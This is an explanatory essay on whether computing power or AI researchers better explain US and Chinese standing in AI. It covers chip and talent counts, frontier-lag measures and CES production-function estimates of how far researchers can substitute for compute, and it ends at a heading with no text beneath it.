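# Compute or Researchers: What Determines a Country's Standing in AI

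## What is being compared: computing power, researchers and national standing

Countries compete in artificial intelligence (AI) mainly with two inputs. One is computing power, or compute, which is the processing power of the specialised chips that developers use to train AI models, test ideas and run finished systems. The other is people who can do AI research and engineering. Most of both is in the United States and China, so the argument over which input better explains a country's standing is largely about those two countries.

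One camp holds that China trails because it lacks chips. US export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese factories cannot yet replace the restricted chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compared Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, with the American market leader Nvidia. Even if Huawei made twice as many chips in 2025 as the highest public estimates, and five times that number in 2027, the computing power it produces would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%. David Feith, in a Hudson Institute publication, links the shortage to national standing, arguing that frontier AI increasingly benefits from scale, which requires chips.

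The other camp holds that China stays close to the United States because of its researchers. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Chan (2026) described how Chinese companies work with limited computing power. They build models that activate only a fraction of their parameters for each piece of text, redesign the attention mechanism to use less memory, and store numbers at lower precision. He said that American models still led by several months or more, but that the Chinese work contained genuine innovations that American researchers recognise.

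People can agree on most of the facts about compute and researchers and still disagree about what follows from them, and one person can see the case for both positions. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026, Dan Wang writes that the United States leads by six to nine months and has roughly seven times China's compute, while China has more researchers and more electricity. He used to think that China was better placed in the long run, with compute as its one giant constraint, but he has changed his mind, partly because the gap in compute keeps widening.

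### What the chips are for

Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute goes into producing a finished model. Experiment compute, which economists also call research compute, goes into testing ideas before and alongside the final training run. Inference compute goes into running the finished model, for customers or for the developer's own staff.

Training compute limits how large a model a country's best-equipped developer can build, so it matters whether the country's chips are concentrated in one company or spread across many. A hundred companies with a thousand chips each cannot easily train the model that one company could train with a hundred thousand. For this reason, Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies could not.

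Experiment compute affects how fast methods improve. An idea for a new model design is of little use until someone has tested it, usually many times and at several sizes. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, gives the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. A researcher who writes a better kernel can run more experiments on the same hardware. The contributions of researchers and chips are hardest to separate here, because every result depends on both.

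Inference compute determines how many users a model can serve at once, and how fast. It lets a country use AI across its economy and, as Parrack adds, in the military if needed. It also brings in revenue. American developers earn far more than Chinese ones, Wang notes in Freedom Frequency, and they spend some of it on hiring engineers from around the world, many of them from China. If AI systems come to do much of the research, inference compute will also become a research input.

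### Counting chips

A country's compute stock is all the AI computing power its developers own or can rent at a given time. Analysts usually measure it against one well-known chip. A B300-equivalent is the processing speed of one Nvidia B300. Older work uses H100-equivalents, based on the Nvidia H100 from 2022.

Production figures are easier to find than figures for stocks, and they show a much larger American lead. Feith cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of about 6.89 million B300-equivalents of US production in 2026 against 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei, a ratio of at least 40 to one. Yet Wang puts the American advantage in capacity at about seven to one and Parrack at nine to one. Much of the difference must come from foreign chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled or rented. Illicit production at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC alone gave China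 the equivalent of about a million H100s, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025).

A country's computing power can be counted by where the chips are or by who uses them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. But location is a poor guide to use, because Chinese developers have rented American chips in data centres outside China. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the infrastructure behind America's advantage also gives Chinese models a platform to spread. Some comparisons mix the two methods. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, wherever it is located. This leaves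 out what American companies run abroad, so it probably understates their advantage.

Access to chips explains who builds the best models better than ownership does, since a rented chip trains a model as well as an owned one. But a government can cut off rented chips overnight. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that closes off overseas chip rental to Chinese AI developers. Rental is also very hard to observe. A May 2026 analysis, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, could only place the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, out of about 20 million sold worldwide since 2022. The upper figure is a ceiling, not a best guess. Any ratio of American to Chinese compute that includes rented chips therefore depends on a number that nobody outside the cloud companies knows.

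A chip's usefulness depends on more than its processing speed. Nvidia's H200, which the Institute for Progress describes as an upgraded H100, has the same processor with more and faster memory. The two chips count as equal by processing speed, but the H200 is better for inference, because a model that writes text has to fetch its parameters from memory again for each new piece of text, which often leaves the processor idle. Large training runs also depend on the links between chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found that the network Huawei built for its own clusters has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's, and that common machine-learning software supports it less well. A national total in B300-equivalents therefore tends to overstate the usable computing power of a country whose chips have slower memory or weaker connections.

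### Counting people

Researcher headcount is the number of people working in a country or company who can do AI research and engineering, with no adjustment for quality. No register of such people exists, so analysts count a proxy instead.

Comparisons of researchers most often count people who publish papers at the leading conferences. Chan mentions that the share of Chinese researchers at NeurIPS, one of the largest, reached as much as half in 2022. Conference data are public and go back years, but they miss people who do not publish. Chan also observes that American companies have pulled back from sharing their best findings, so the count misses some of the people who matter most to American standing. The results also depend on what is counted. The same edition of Stanford University's AI Index gives China 23.2% of all AI publications, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds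 China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), and 41% of the top papers, according to Caixin Global (2026). A researcher from Beijing who works in California counts towards China by origin but towards the United States by employer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* goes by employer when it gives Chinese organisations 37% of the world's top AI researchers and American ones 32%, and it warns that other metrics support other conclusions.

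The author lists of model reports are a closer measure of the people who build frontier systems. They work well for Chinese developers, who often publish detailed reports with their models, but badly for companies that keep their methods secret. Staff numbers cover those companies but count salespeople along with researchers. Graduate counts indicate the future supply of researchers, though some graduates will emigrate.

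Any headcount gives a new graduate the same weight as the inventor of a widely used method. It also ignores how researchers are organised. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. Researchers spread over dozens of companies may repeat one another's failed experiments or try a wider range of ideas, and the headcount is the same in both cases. Access to compute also affects where researchers choose to work. Wang lists better access among the reasons why Chinese researchers move to the United States.

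### Measuring national standing

The most common measure of standing is the frontier lag, the number of months by which one country's best model trails another's. Scaling01 distinguishes two versions. The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader first had the ability that the follower has today. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current ability, which makes it a forecast.

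Both require a common scale of ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index assigns each model a capability *C* and each benchmark, or standard test, a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. It assumes that the model's expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))), so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. Fitting all the scores at once places models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. A rival index from the firm Artificial Analysis is a weighted average of test scores, with more than half the weight on agent tasks and short coding problems.

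The choice matters a great deal. Scaling01 estimated how far Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, stood behind the American frontier:

| Index | Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | backward, from neighbouring US models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis | backward, from trend lines | 2.9 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | backward, from neighbouring US models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
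| Epoch Capabilities Index | backward, from trend lines | 6.1 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | forward, until Chinese models match Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 11 |

The same model can therefore be placed either five weeks or almost a year behind. The scores are also less precise than their decimals suggest. The 90% interval around Kimi K3's score on Epoch's index was 4.3 points wide. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so the uncertainty in the score alone equals nearly four months of progress. Estimates over a longer period are steadier. Epoch AI reports that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and never by less than four.

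All these figures compare public releases, so the lag between unreleased models could be longer or shorter than the published one. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it.

News reports tend to cite the benchmark gap, the difference between two countries' best scores. It stood at 2.7% in Stanford's 2026 index, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October and called that the lowest on record. A small gap in scores does not imply a short lag. On a test with a maximum score, good models all score near the top, and when many developers train for a test, their models look closer than they are. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, tried to guard against this by using nine benchmarks, including two that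 developers could not have trained on. It placed DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind.

A third measure is the number of leading models or developers a country has, which doesn't show whether it has the best model. Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index lists 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China, while Gul's count of strong companies puts China ahead.

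A country can also succeed in AI by using it widely. According to a Microsoft report cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, the United States ranked 24th in the share of people using generative AI in the second half of 2025. It was well behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, neither of which leads in building models. Chan believes that Chinese policymakers care more about adoption than about reaching the frontier first. If he is right, China's frontier lag could last for years and the country could still get much of what it wants.

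### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Compute matters more than researchers" can mean at least three things.

The claim that compute determines a country's standing in AI can mean that the two are correlated, so countries with more chips have better models. The United States and China fit this pattern, but two countries are a tiny sample. Some of the causation also runs the other way, since good models earn revenue that pays for more chips.

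Saying that compute determines a country's standing can mean that compute is the binding constraint, so that extra researchers would add almost nothing until the supply of chips grew. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* leans toward this view, arguing that compute partly bottlenecks advances in algorithms and that talent is therefore worth less than it seems. A partial bottleneck makes an extra researcher less valuable, but not worthless. The binding constraint can also differ between countries and change over time. For example, chips could limit Chinese developers while electricity limits American ones.

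The claim that compute matters more than researchers can also mean that an extra dollar spent on chips improves a country's best model more than an extra dollar spent on researchers' salaries. The comparison is usually made in money because chips and people have no natural unit in common. If *Q* is the quality of the country's best model, *C* its compute, *L* its researchers, and *p*<sub>C</sub> and *p*<sub>L</sub> their prices, the claim is that (∂*Q*/∂*C*)/*p*<sub>C</sub> is greater than (∂*Q*/∂*L*)/*p*<sub>L</sub>. This can be true when neither input is a binding constraint. It can also be false in a country that leads because of its chips, if the country already has so many that it is now shorter of good researchers.

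A ranking of countries by chips and model quality can show only whether the two are correlated. To show that computing power or researchers are the binding constraint, we need to see what happens when one changes and the other doesn't. To compare their marginal values, we need to know how a country's standing responds to each and the price of each.

Differences in capital, energy and data between countries can be mistaken for effects of chips or researchers. Capital buys both, and according to Stanford's 2026 index, private AI investment was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure excludes large state spending. Energy limits how many chips a country can run, and China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with about 200 in the United States. Data can improve a model without any change in chips or researchers,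 which is one reason Chinese local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to record training data.

Distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes the frontier lag harder to interpret, because a follower that learns from the leader's models benefits from both the leader's chips and its researchers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all documented large distillation campaigns, and Anthropic attributes several of them to Chinese companies. Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and cannot fully explain China's progress. Scaling01 is sure it explains some of that progress but does not know how much.

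## How computing power and researchers combine: the economic theory

Economists describe how inputs turn into output with a production function, a formula that takes the amount of each input and gives the amount produced. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, wrote one for AI research. Its inputs are experiment compute, *K*, and researchers, *L*. Its output, *F*, is the amount of effective research that a company or country does in a given period:

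*F* = (γ*K*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − γ)*L*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1, and a higher γ gives compute more influence on the result. The number σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants the same amount of research at the lowest cost will use σ% more compute per researcher. The exponent ρ (rho) is another way of expressing σ, and is negative when σ is below 1 and positive when σ is above 1. Because σ is the same for every mix of inputs, economists call *F* a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. Doubling both inputs doubles *F*.

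If σ is below 1, compute and researchers are complements, and the scarcer one limits output. If a country's compute is fixed, *F* can never exceed γ<sup>1/ρ</sup>*K*, however many researchers it hires. Output has a similar ceiling if the country keeps buying chips but its number of researchers is fixed.

The formula is undefined at σ = 1, where ρ is zero, but as σ approaches 1, *F* approaches *K*<sup>γ</sup>*L*<sup>1−γ</sup>, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas function. Output then has no ceiling, because doubling one input multiplies output by the same factor however much of that input the country already has.

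If σ is above 1, computing power and researchers are substitutes. A country could in principle do research with only one of them, and more of one can always make up for less of the other.

In practice, a σ just below 1 is not very different from a σ just above 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from Forethought, calculates how much faster research could go with unlimited researchers and no extra compute, if the two inputs start out equal and γ is 0.5. The limit is twice the present speed at σ = 0.5, but 32 times at σ = 0.83 and about 1,000 times at σ = 0.91. No country has 32 times as many researchers as its main rival, so the higher limits hardly matter for a comparison of countries today.

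### Two countries

In a hypothetical example where γ is 0.5, Country A has 10 units of compute and 1 unit of researchers, while Country B has 1 unit of compute and 2 units of researchers.

| σ | A's output | B's output | A's output as a multiple of B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 1.46 | 2.97 |

A is ahead in every row, but its lead is smallest when the inputs are complements, because much of its compute then sits waiting for someone with an idea to test. What each country would gain from doubling one input differs much more:

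| σ | A doubles researchers | A doubles compute | B doubles researchers | B doubles compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +83% | +5% | +20% | +50% |
| 1 | +41% | +41% | +41% | +41% |
| 2 | +21% | +73% | +54% | +37% |

When compute and researchers are complements, a country rich in compute gains most from adding researchers, and a country poor in compute gains most from adding chips. A is ahead because of its chips, but even an unlimited supply of them would raise its output by only 10%. B could catch up with A by increasing its compute by two-thirds or by employing five times as many researchers. So at σ = 0.5, which input matters more depends on the country, and the right policy for one would be wrong for the other.

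When the inputs are substitutes, each country instead gains most from doubling the input it already has in abundance. Only at σ = 1 are the relative gains from doubling each input the same in both countries.

At σ = 0.5, an additional researcher adds about seven times as much in A as in B, so employers in A can afford to pay more, which gives researchers a reason to move there. An additional chip adds about 54 times as much in B as in A, which creates a strong incentive to get chips into B by any available route.

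A has to buy ten units of compute to double its stock and B only one, so it is fairer to compare what an extra dollar adds. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard result in economics to AI companies. A company that keeps its costs as low as possible buys each input until the last dollar spent on it adds as much research as the last dollar spent on any other. If it could still gain by moving money from salaries to chips, it would move the money. So in a country where companies can buy all the chips and hire all the people they want at market prices, neither input matters more by this measure. Export controls keep Chinese companies from buying all the best chips they want. If they could spend another dollar on those chips at the normal price, it would probably do more for them than another dollar of salaries.

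### What the numbers depend on

The inputs and the value of γ in the example are invented. With γ at one-third and σ still at 0.5, B's output is 5% higher than A's. With γ at two-thirds, A's output is 2.08 times B's.

Worse, γ has no meaning until someone chooses the units. Embrey (2019), in *On the Benefits of Normalization in Production Functions*, shows this with a goldsmith who spends $4,000 on 100 grams of gold and $4,000 on a month of skilled labour. Gold is half of the spending whatever the units, but at σ = 0.5, the γ that fits these choices is 0.99 if gold is measured in grams and 0.0001 if in tonnes.

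The comparison of the two countries has the same problem. If we measure compute in a unit ten times as large and leave γ at 0.5, A's output rises from 1.36 to 5.25 times B's, and doubling either input now raises A's output by 33%, even though neither country has changed. The results differ because, by keeping the same γ, we in effect assume that research needs ten times as much compute per researcher as before.

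Embrey's remedy is to divide each input by a reference amount, such as the average in the data. For a buyer who minimises costs, γ then equals compute's share of spending at that reference point, whatever the units. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute accounts for 59% to 75% of AI companies' research spending, which would put γ at about two-thirds for a typical company.

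The general lesson about complements still holds, but scarcity has to be judged relative to what research requires. Nobody can tell whether a country is short of chips or researchers just by counting them, because even the country with the most chips per researcher could have too few chips for its research.

### Reasons to expect complements, and reasons to expect substitutes

The main argument that computing power and researchers are complements is that researchers have to test their ideas, and a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson regards whether important software improvements carry over from small models to large ones as a crux in the debate over how far such improvements alone can take AI. If ideas have to be tested at full size, each promising one needs an expensive experiment, and adding researchers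 mostly lengthens the wait for chips.

Whitfill and Wu have a second version of their formula for this case. They replace *K* with *xK*/*K*<sub>T</sub>, the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, where *K*<sub>T</sub> is the compute used to train those models. The factor *x* measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, *x* is 1,000. In this version, a country gains nothing from doubling its experiment compute if the compute for its largest training runs doubles too. More efficient algorithms do not help either, since they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full-size runs in the same proportion. A country willing to trail the frontier would have an easier time, since it can test its ideas on smaller models.

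Forethought replies that over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it has not. This is a good argument against the strict version of the bottleneck claim, though the number of experiments could have grown at the few companies that make most of the advances even as the worldwide total fell.

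The argument that researchers can substitute for compute is that better thinking reduces the computation they need. A larger or better team can choose more promising experiments, design them to yield more information, stop failing ones early, and write kernels that use less compute. Some improvements, such as better training data or better tools around a finished model, need few large experiments. Forethought argues that researchers will take whichever of these routes makes the best use of what they have, so compute is a hard limit only if it limits every route.

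The time researchers have to adapt may also matter. Economists tend to find higher values of σ over long periods than over short ones. Forethought draws on an explanation by the economist Charles Jones that producers are stuck with their present methods at first and later invent ones that suit the inputs they have. On this view, a country that loses access to chips suffers most in the first year or two, while its researchers still work as if chips were plentiful.

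Each argument is probably right about some kinds of research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish work whose results take little computing power to check, such as making a finished model run faster, from work whose results take a lot, such as designing a new model architecture. Researchers can make a lot of progress with few chips on the first kind but not the second. A single σ for a whole country is therefore an average over its research projects, and it would change if the mix of projects changed.

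### Where the formula fits badly

Like any headcount, *L* treats all researchers as equal. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The usual formula implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. Forethought reports a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was a factor of six. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but an effect even half as large would outweigh the differences in headcount between the United States and China.

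Counting a better researcher as several ordinary ones is a crude way to account for talent. If we multiply *L* by six in the example at σ = 0.5, A's output quadruples while B's rises by only 38%, because B has too few chips for the added talent. But good judgement about which experiments to run should be worth most where experiments are scarce, and the formula leaves this out.

Tadepalli instead splits research into many tasks that complement one another, and asks which of them each kind of worker can do at all. If nobody in a country can do an essential task, adding more people who can't do it doesn't help. This only partly deals with the example of Radford and the students because, as Tadepalli admits, quality and quantity are still interchangeable within a single task.

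*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025; not the Jones of the growth model below) applies a similar model to research machines of every kind, from microscopes to AI. In this model, a 1% improvement in the machines speeds up research by *s*%, where *s* is the machines' share of research spending. Because the tasks are complements, this share falls as the machines improve, and the tasks people still have to do take up more of the budget. A country with very good machines, like country A in the example, therefore gains less and less from improving them.

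Parallel work has diminishing returns because teams duplicate one another's work and some experiments cannot start before others have finished. Economists usually allow for this by raising *F* to a power λ (lambda) of at most 1. If λ were 0.5, A would have 1.36 times B's output but only 1.17 times its pace of progress. A lead in either input would then add less to the pace of progress than to output. Ho and Whitfill consider even this correction insufficient because it sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so the model still gives infinite progress in five minutes with infinitely many researchers.

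The example's most serious weakness for comparing countries may be that each country uses only its own ideas. In practice, researchers read one another's papers. Ho and Whitfill mention that language models use residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a network and owe much to work on computer vision, and that OpenAI often builds on academic research. An idea that country A found after a thousand failed experiments may take country B only one to reproduce. Such spillovers make a follower look more productive than its own chips and researchers could make it, so anyone who compares national inputs with national results will tend to credit the follower's researchers with discoveries made elsewhere. The effect should weaken as American companies publish less.

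Economists usually estimate σ in settings where the ratio of the two inputs varies by a factor of about two, as Forethought points out, but in the example A has twenty times as much compute per researcher as B. The CES form is popular because it is mathematically convenient, and nobody has tested it over such a wide range. The result that unlimited chips would raise A's output by only 10% depends on extrapolating well beyond the tested range. The formula is much safer for small changes, such as 10% more researchers.

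### Adding time

The CES function describes a single period. It has no memory, so last year's discoveries make no difference to this year's research. The main rival comes from a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995, in which ideas accumulate. If *S* is the level of algorithmic efficiency, its rate of improvement is

d*S*/d*t* = δ*R*<sup>λ</sup>*S*<sup>1−β</sup>

*R* is research effort, λ again allows for duplicated work, and δ sets the overall speed. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is above zero, the same research effort improves *S* by a smaller percentage each year as *S* grows, so steady growth takes ever more research. Cunningham and colleagues note that economists have found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

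In the original model, *R* is the number of researchers, and compute does not appear. Most economists who apply the model to AI add compute, and Whitfill and Wu do so by using the CES function for *R*. This combines the two models. The CES part determines how much research a country does this year, and the Jones part determines what that research adds to the research of earlier years.

A lead in research also implies a frontier lag, the time by which B's methods trail A's. Suppose that research effort grows at the same steady rate in both countries and that no ideas cross the border. In the long run, A's algorithmic efficiency is then (*F*<sub>A</sub>/*F*<sub>B</sub>)<sup>λ/β</sup> times B's. The lead settles at this ratio instead of growing because A has already used up the easier ideas. In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year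 and that λ/β is about 1. With these values, B's methods would be 3.4 months behind A's at σ = 0.5, 8.8 months at σ = 1 and 11.9 months at σ = 2. If λ/β were 2, each lag would double.

That covers only methods. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, what an AI system can do depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, so compute matters both for testing ideas and for building the model. Suppose A also has ten times B's training compute, and training compute grows 4.5-fold a year in both countries, which is about the historical rate. B's best model is then 12 months behind A's at σ = 0.5 and 16 months behind at σ = 2. Most of the lag comes from the difference in the size of the training runs, and σ matters much less than it did for methods alone.

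Epoch AI's average lag for Chinese models is shorter than that, at seven months, although estimates of the American lead in compute are close to ten to one. Ideas crossing borders, distillation, or a wrong guess at any of the parameters could explain the difference.

Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the right shape of the function, since it depends on how much intelligence helps in research, which economists understand poorly. Many decisions don't require knowing the whole shape. A government choosing between more visas and more data centres needs to know only how much a little more of each input would add to what the country has now. As one inexpensive way to find out, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. In the example at σ = 0.5, a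 manager in country A would answer 83% for researchers, 5% for compute and 100% for both.

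## Estimates of how far researchers can replace computing power

AI companies' choices between hiring more researchers and renting more chips give a clue to how well one can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu used such choices to make the first estimate of σ for AI research. Their data cover OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. They got two answers, one far above 1 and the other about zero.

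### Inferring σ from what companies buy

The method works because compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers. If researchers' pay rises tenfold relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use 3.2 times as much compute per researcher at σ = 0.5, ten times as much at σ = 1 and a hundred times as much at σ = 2. We can therefore estimate σ from how much the ratio of compute to researchers changed when relative prices changed.

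As before, *K* is experiment compute, *L* is researchers and γ is the weight on compute. If *w* is a researcher's pay and *r* the price of a unit of compute, a cost-minimising company chooses its inputs so that

ln(*K*/*L*) = σ ln(*w*/*r*) + σ ln(γ/(1 − γ))

The last term is a constant, so a plot of ln(*K*/*L*) against ln(*w*/*r*) should be a straight line with slope σ. Whitfill and Wu fitted this line by regression, giving each company its own constant so that consistent differences between companies in compute per head do not affect the slope.

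The slope was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Taken at face value, this makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

They then estimated their version with near-frontier experiments. The price of an experiment there rises with *K*<sub>T</sub>, the compute used to train the company's largest models, and the equation becomes

ln(*K*/*L*) = σ ln(*w*/*r*) + (1 − σ) ln *K*<sub>T</sub> + constant

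Whitfill and Wu again took the coefficient on ln(*w*/*r*) as their estimate of σ, and this time it was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At σ = 0 the inputs are perfect complements, and extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

### Why the same data give opposite answers

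A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Between two years, pay rises tenfold relative to the price of compute. The company's training compute and experiment compute both grow 1,000-fold, and its research staff grows fourfold.

If we count raw compute, each researcher now has 250 times as much, after a tenfold change in relative prices. That gives an elasticity of substitution of σ = ln 250/ln 10, or about 2.4.

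σ can also be calculated by counting near-frontier experiments. Each one needs 1,000 times as much compute as before, so it costs 100 times as much relative to a researcher's pay. The company's experiment compute also grew 1,000-fold, so it can run the same number of experiments, but it now has four times as many researchers. Experiments per researcher therefore fell to a quarter of their previous level as their relative price rose 100-fold, which gives σ = ln 4/ln 100, or 0.30.

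Both counts cover the same purchases. The company's spending on compute has risen 25-fold relative to its spending on pay. If compute became cheaper, the company shifted its spending towards the cheaper input, as a buyer would if one input could replace the other. If experiments became more expensive, it shifted its spending towards the more expensive input, presumably because it could not do without it. The disagreement is about whether the thing researchers need from chips became cheaper or more expensive.

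Which count is right depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. The raw count implies that this size never changes, and the other count implies that it grows in step with the largest models. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but an intermediate assumption does not produce a sensible intermediate σ. Suppose that useful experiments in the example grew 30-fold. Each then costs three times as much relative to pay, yet the company runs eight times as many per researcher. No value of σ can explain why the company would run more experiments per researcher when they had become relatively more expensive. Something other than prices must have changed its behaviour, such as the discovery that large models were worth building, or a large increase in money from investors.

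Whitfill and Wu see advantages in both versions. The data for raw compute are better, but if the raw version were right, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the slope, which fell from 2.58 to about zero. This drop is a serious objection to the raw version only if the second regression is sound, and there is a problem with its data.

### What the data can bear

The data on experiment compute, which companies almost never disclose, are the coarsest. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024. They set experiment compute at one-third of training compute for every company in every year.

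The raw estimate can still hold if the true ratio was steady, because even a tenfold error in the assumed ratio would change only the constant, not the slope. The slope would be biased if the true ratio drifted over the decade.

The assumption is a bigger problem for the second estimate. It makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same in all 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong for this reason. It also changes what the regression measures. Once we hold training compute fixed, experiment compute is fixed too, so only the number of staff in *K*/*L* can vary. The estimate of −0.10 therefore means only that, for a given amount of training compute, companies did not have fewer employees when pay was high relative to the price of compute. It does not measure how companies react when they can run more or fewer experiments. The regression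 explains 98% of the variation, but this is unimpressive because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) has since provided better figures for a few companies. It uses documents that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published before selling shares in Hong Kong. Final training runs took an estimated 22.6% of MiniMax's spending on research and development compute, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 9.6% of OpenAI's. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other development work. OpenAI therefore spent more than nine dollars on this other work for every dollar of final training, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed 33 cents. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because the press report's training figure probably includes much of what Denain and Wu count as exploration.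 Their figures cover about a year for each company, which is too short to show whether the ratio changed over time.

The staff numbers come from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from other employees. Researchers have probably become a smaller share of the staff, because OpenAI and Anthropic have hired many people to sell and support products since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. If so, the data overstate the growth in researchers, and the raw estimate of σ is too low.

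The pay data are reliable for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, when their financial statements gave total spending on staff. For other companies and years, Whitfill and Wu estimated salaries from job advertisements, visa records, news reports and websites where employees report their pay, and assumed that salary was 40% of total compensation. For the price of compute, they used the rental rate at each company's cloud provider, but had to guess in some cases which chips the company was using.

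The sample also includes only four companies. DeepMind supplies 11 of the 27 observations, and DeepSeek's data cover only two years. The standard errors account for likely similarities among observations from the same company, but this correction is unreliable with so few companies. When Whitfill and Wu simulated errors in the underlying data, the standard errors grew to 0.66 and 0.42.

They also tried other samples and methods (standard errors in brackets):

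| Sample or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Adjusted price of compute | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but this overstates the similarity in the first column. The estimate for 2020 onwards is too imprecise to rule out complements, and the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, in the range for complements.

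The 0.89, which seems to overturn the main result, comes from an adjustment that corrects the price of compute but not the quantity. Better algorithms let a company run the same experiment with less computation. The adjustment treats this as a further fall in the price of compute, assuming that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months. The same rise in compute per researcher then follows a much larger change in relative prices, so the slope is smaller. But an algorithm that halves the computation an experiment needs also doubles the number of experiments a company can run on its chips. If the quantity were corrected too, the estimate would go back above 1, because companies would have spent a growing share of their money on compute while its price fell even faster than the raw prices suggest.

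Another weakness is that companies choose both inputs themselves. If researchers become better at using large clusters, for example, their pay may rise and their employers may also give them more compute, which would look like a response to prices in the regression. For the last row of the table, Whitfill and Wu therefore used only the part of the change in relative prices that they could predict from local wages for skilled workers, which a single AI company hardly affects, and the estimates barely changed.

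However, this helps less than it appears to. Local wages, training compute and compute per employee all rose over the decade, and the regressions do not remove trends the companies share. Anything else that made developers want more compute over the same years will look like an effect of prices. The obvious candidate is that developers learned how much models improve with size. In the formula, this is a rise in γ, which the method requires to stay constant.

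### Do companies spend the way the model assumes?

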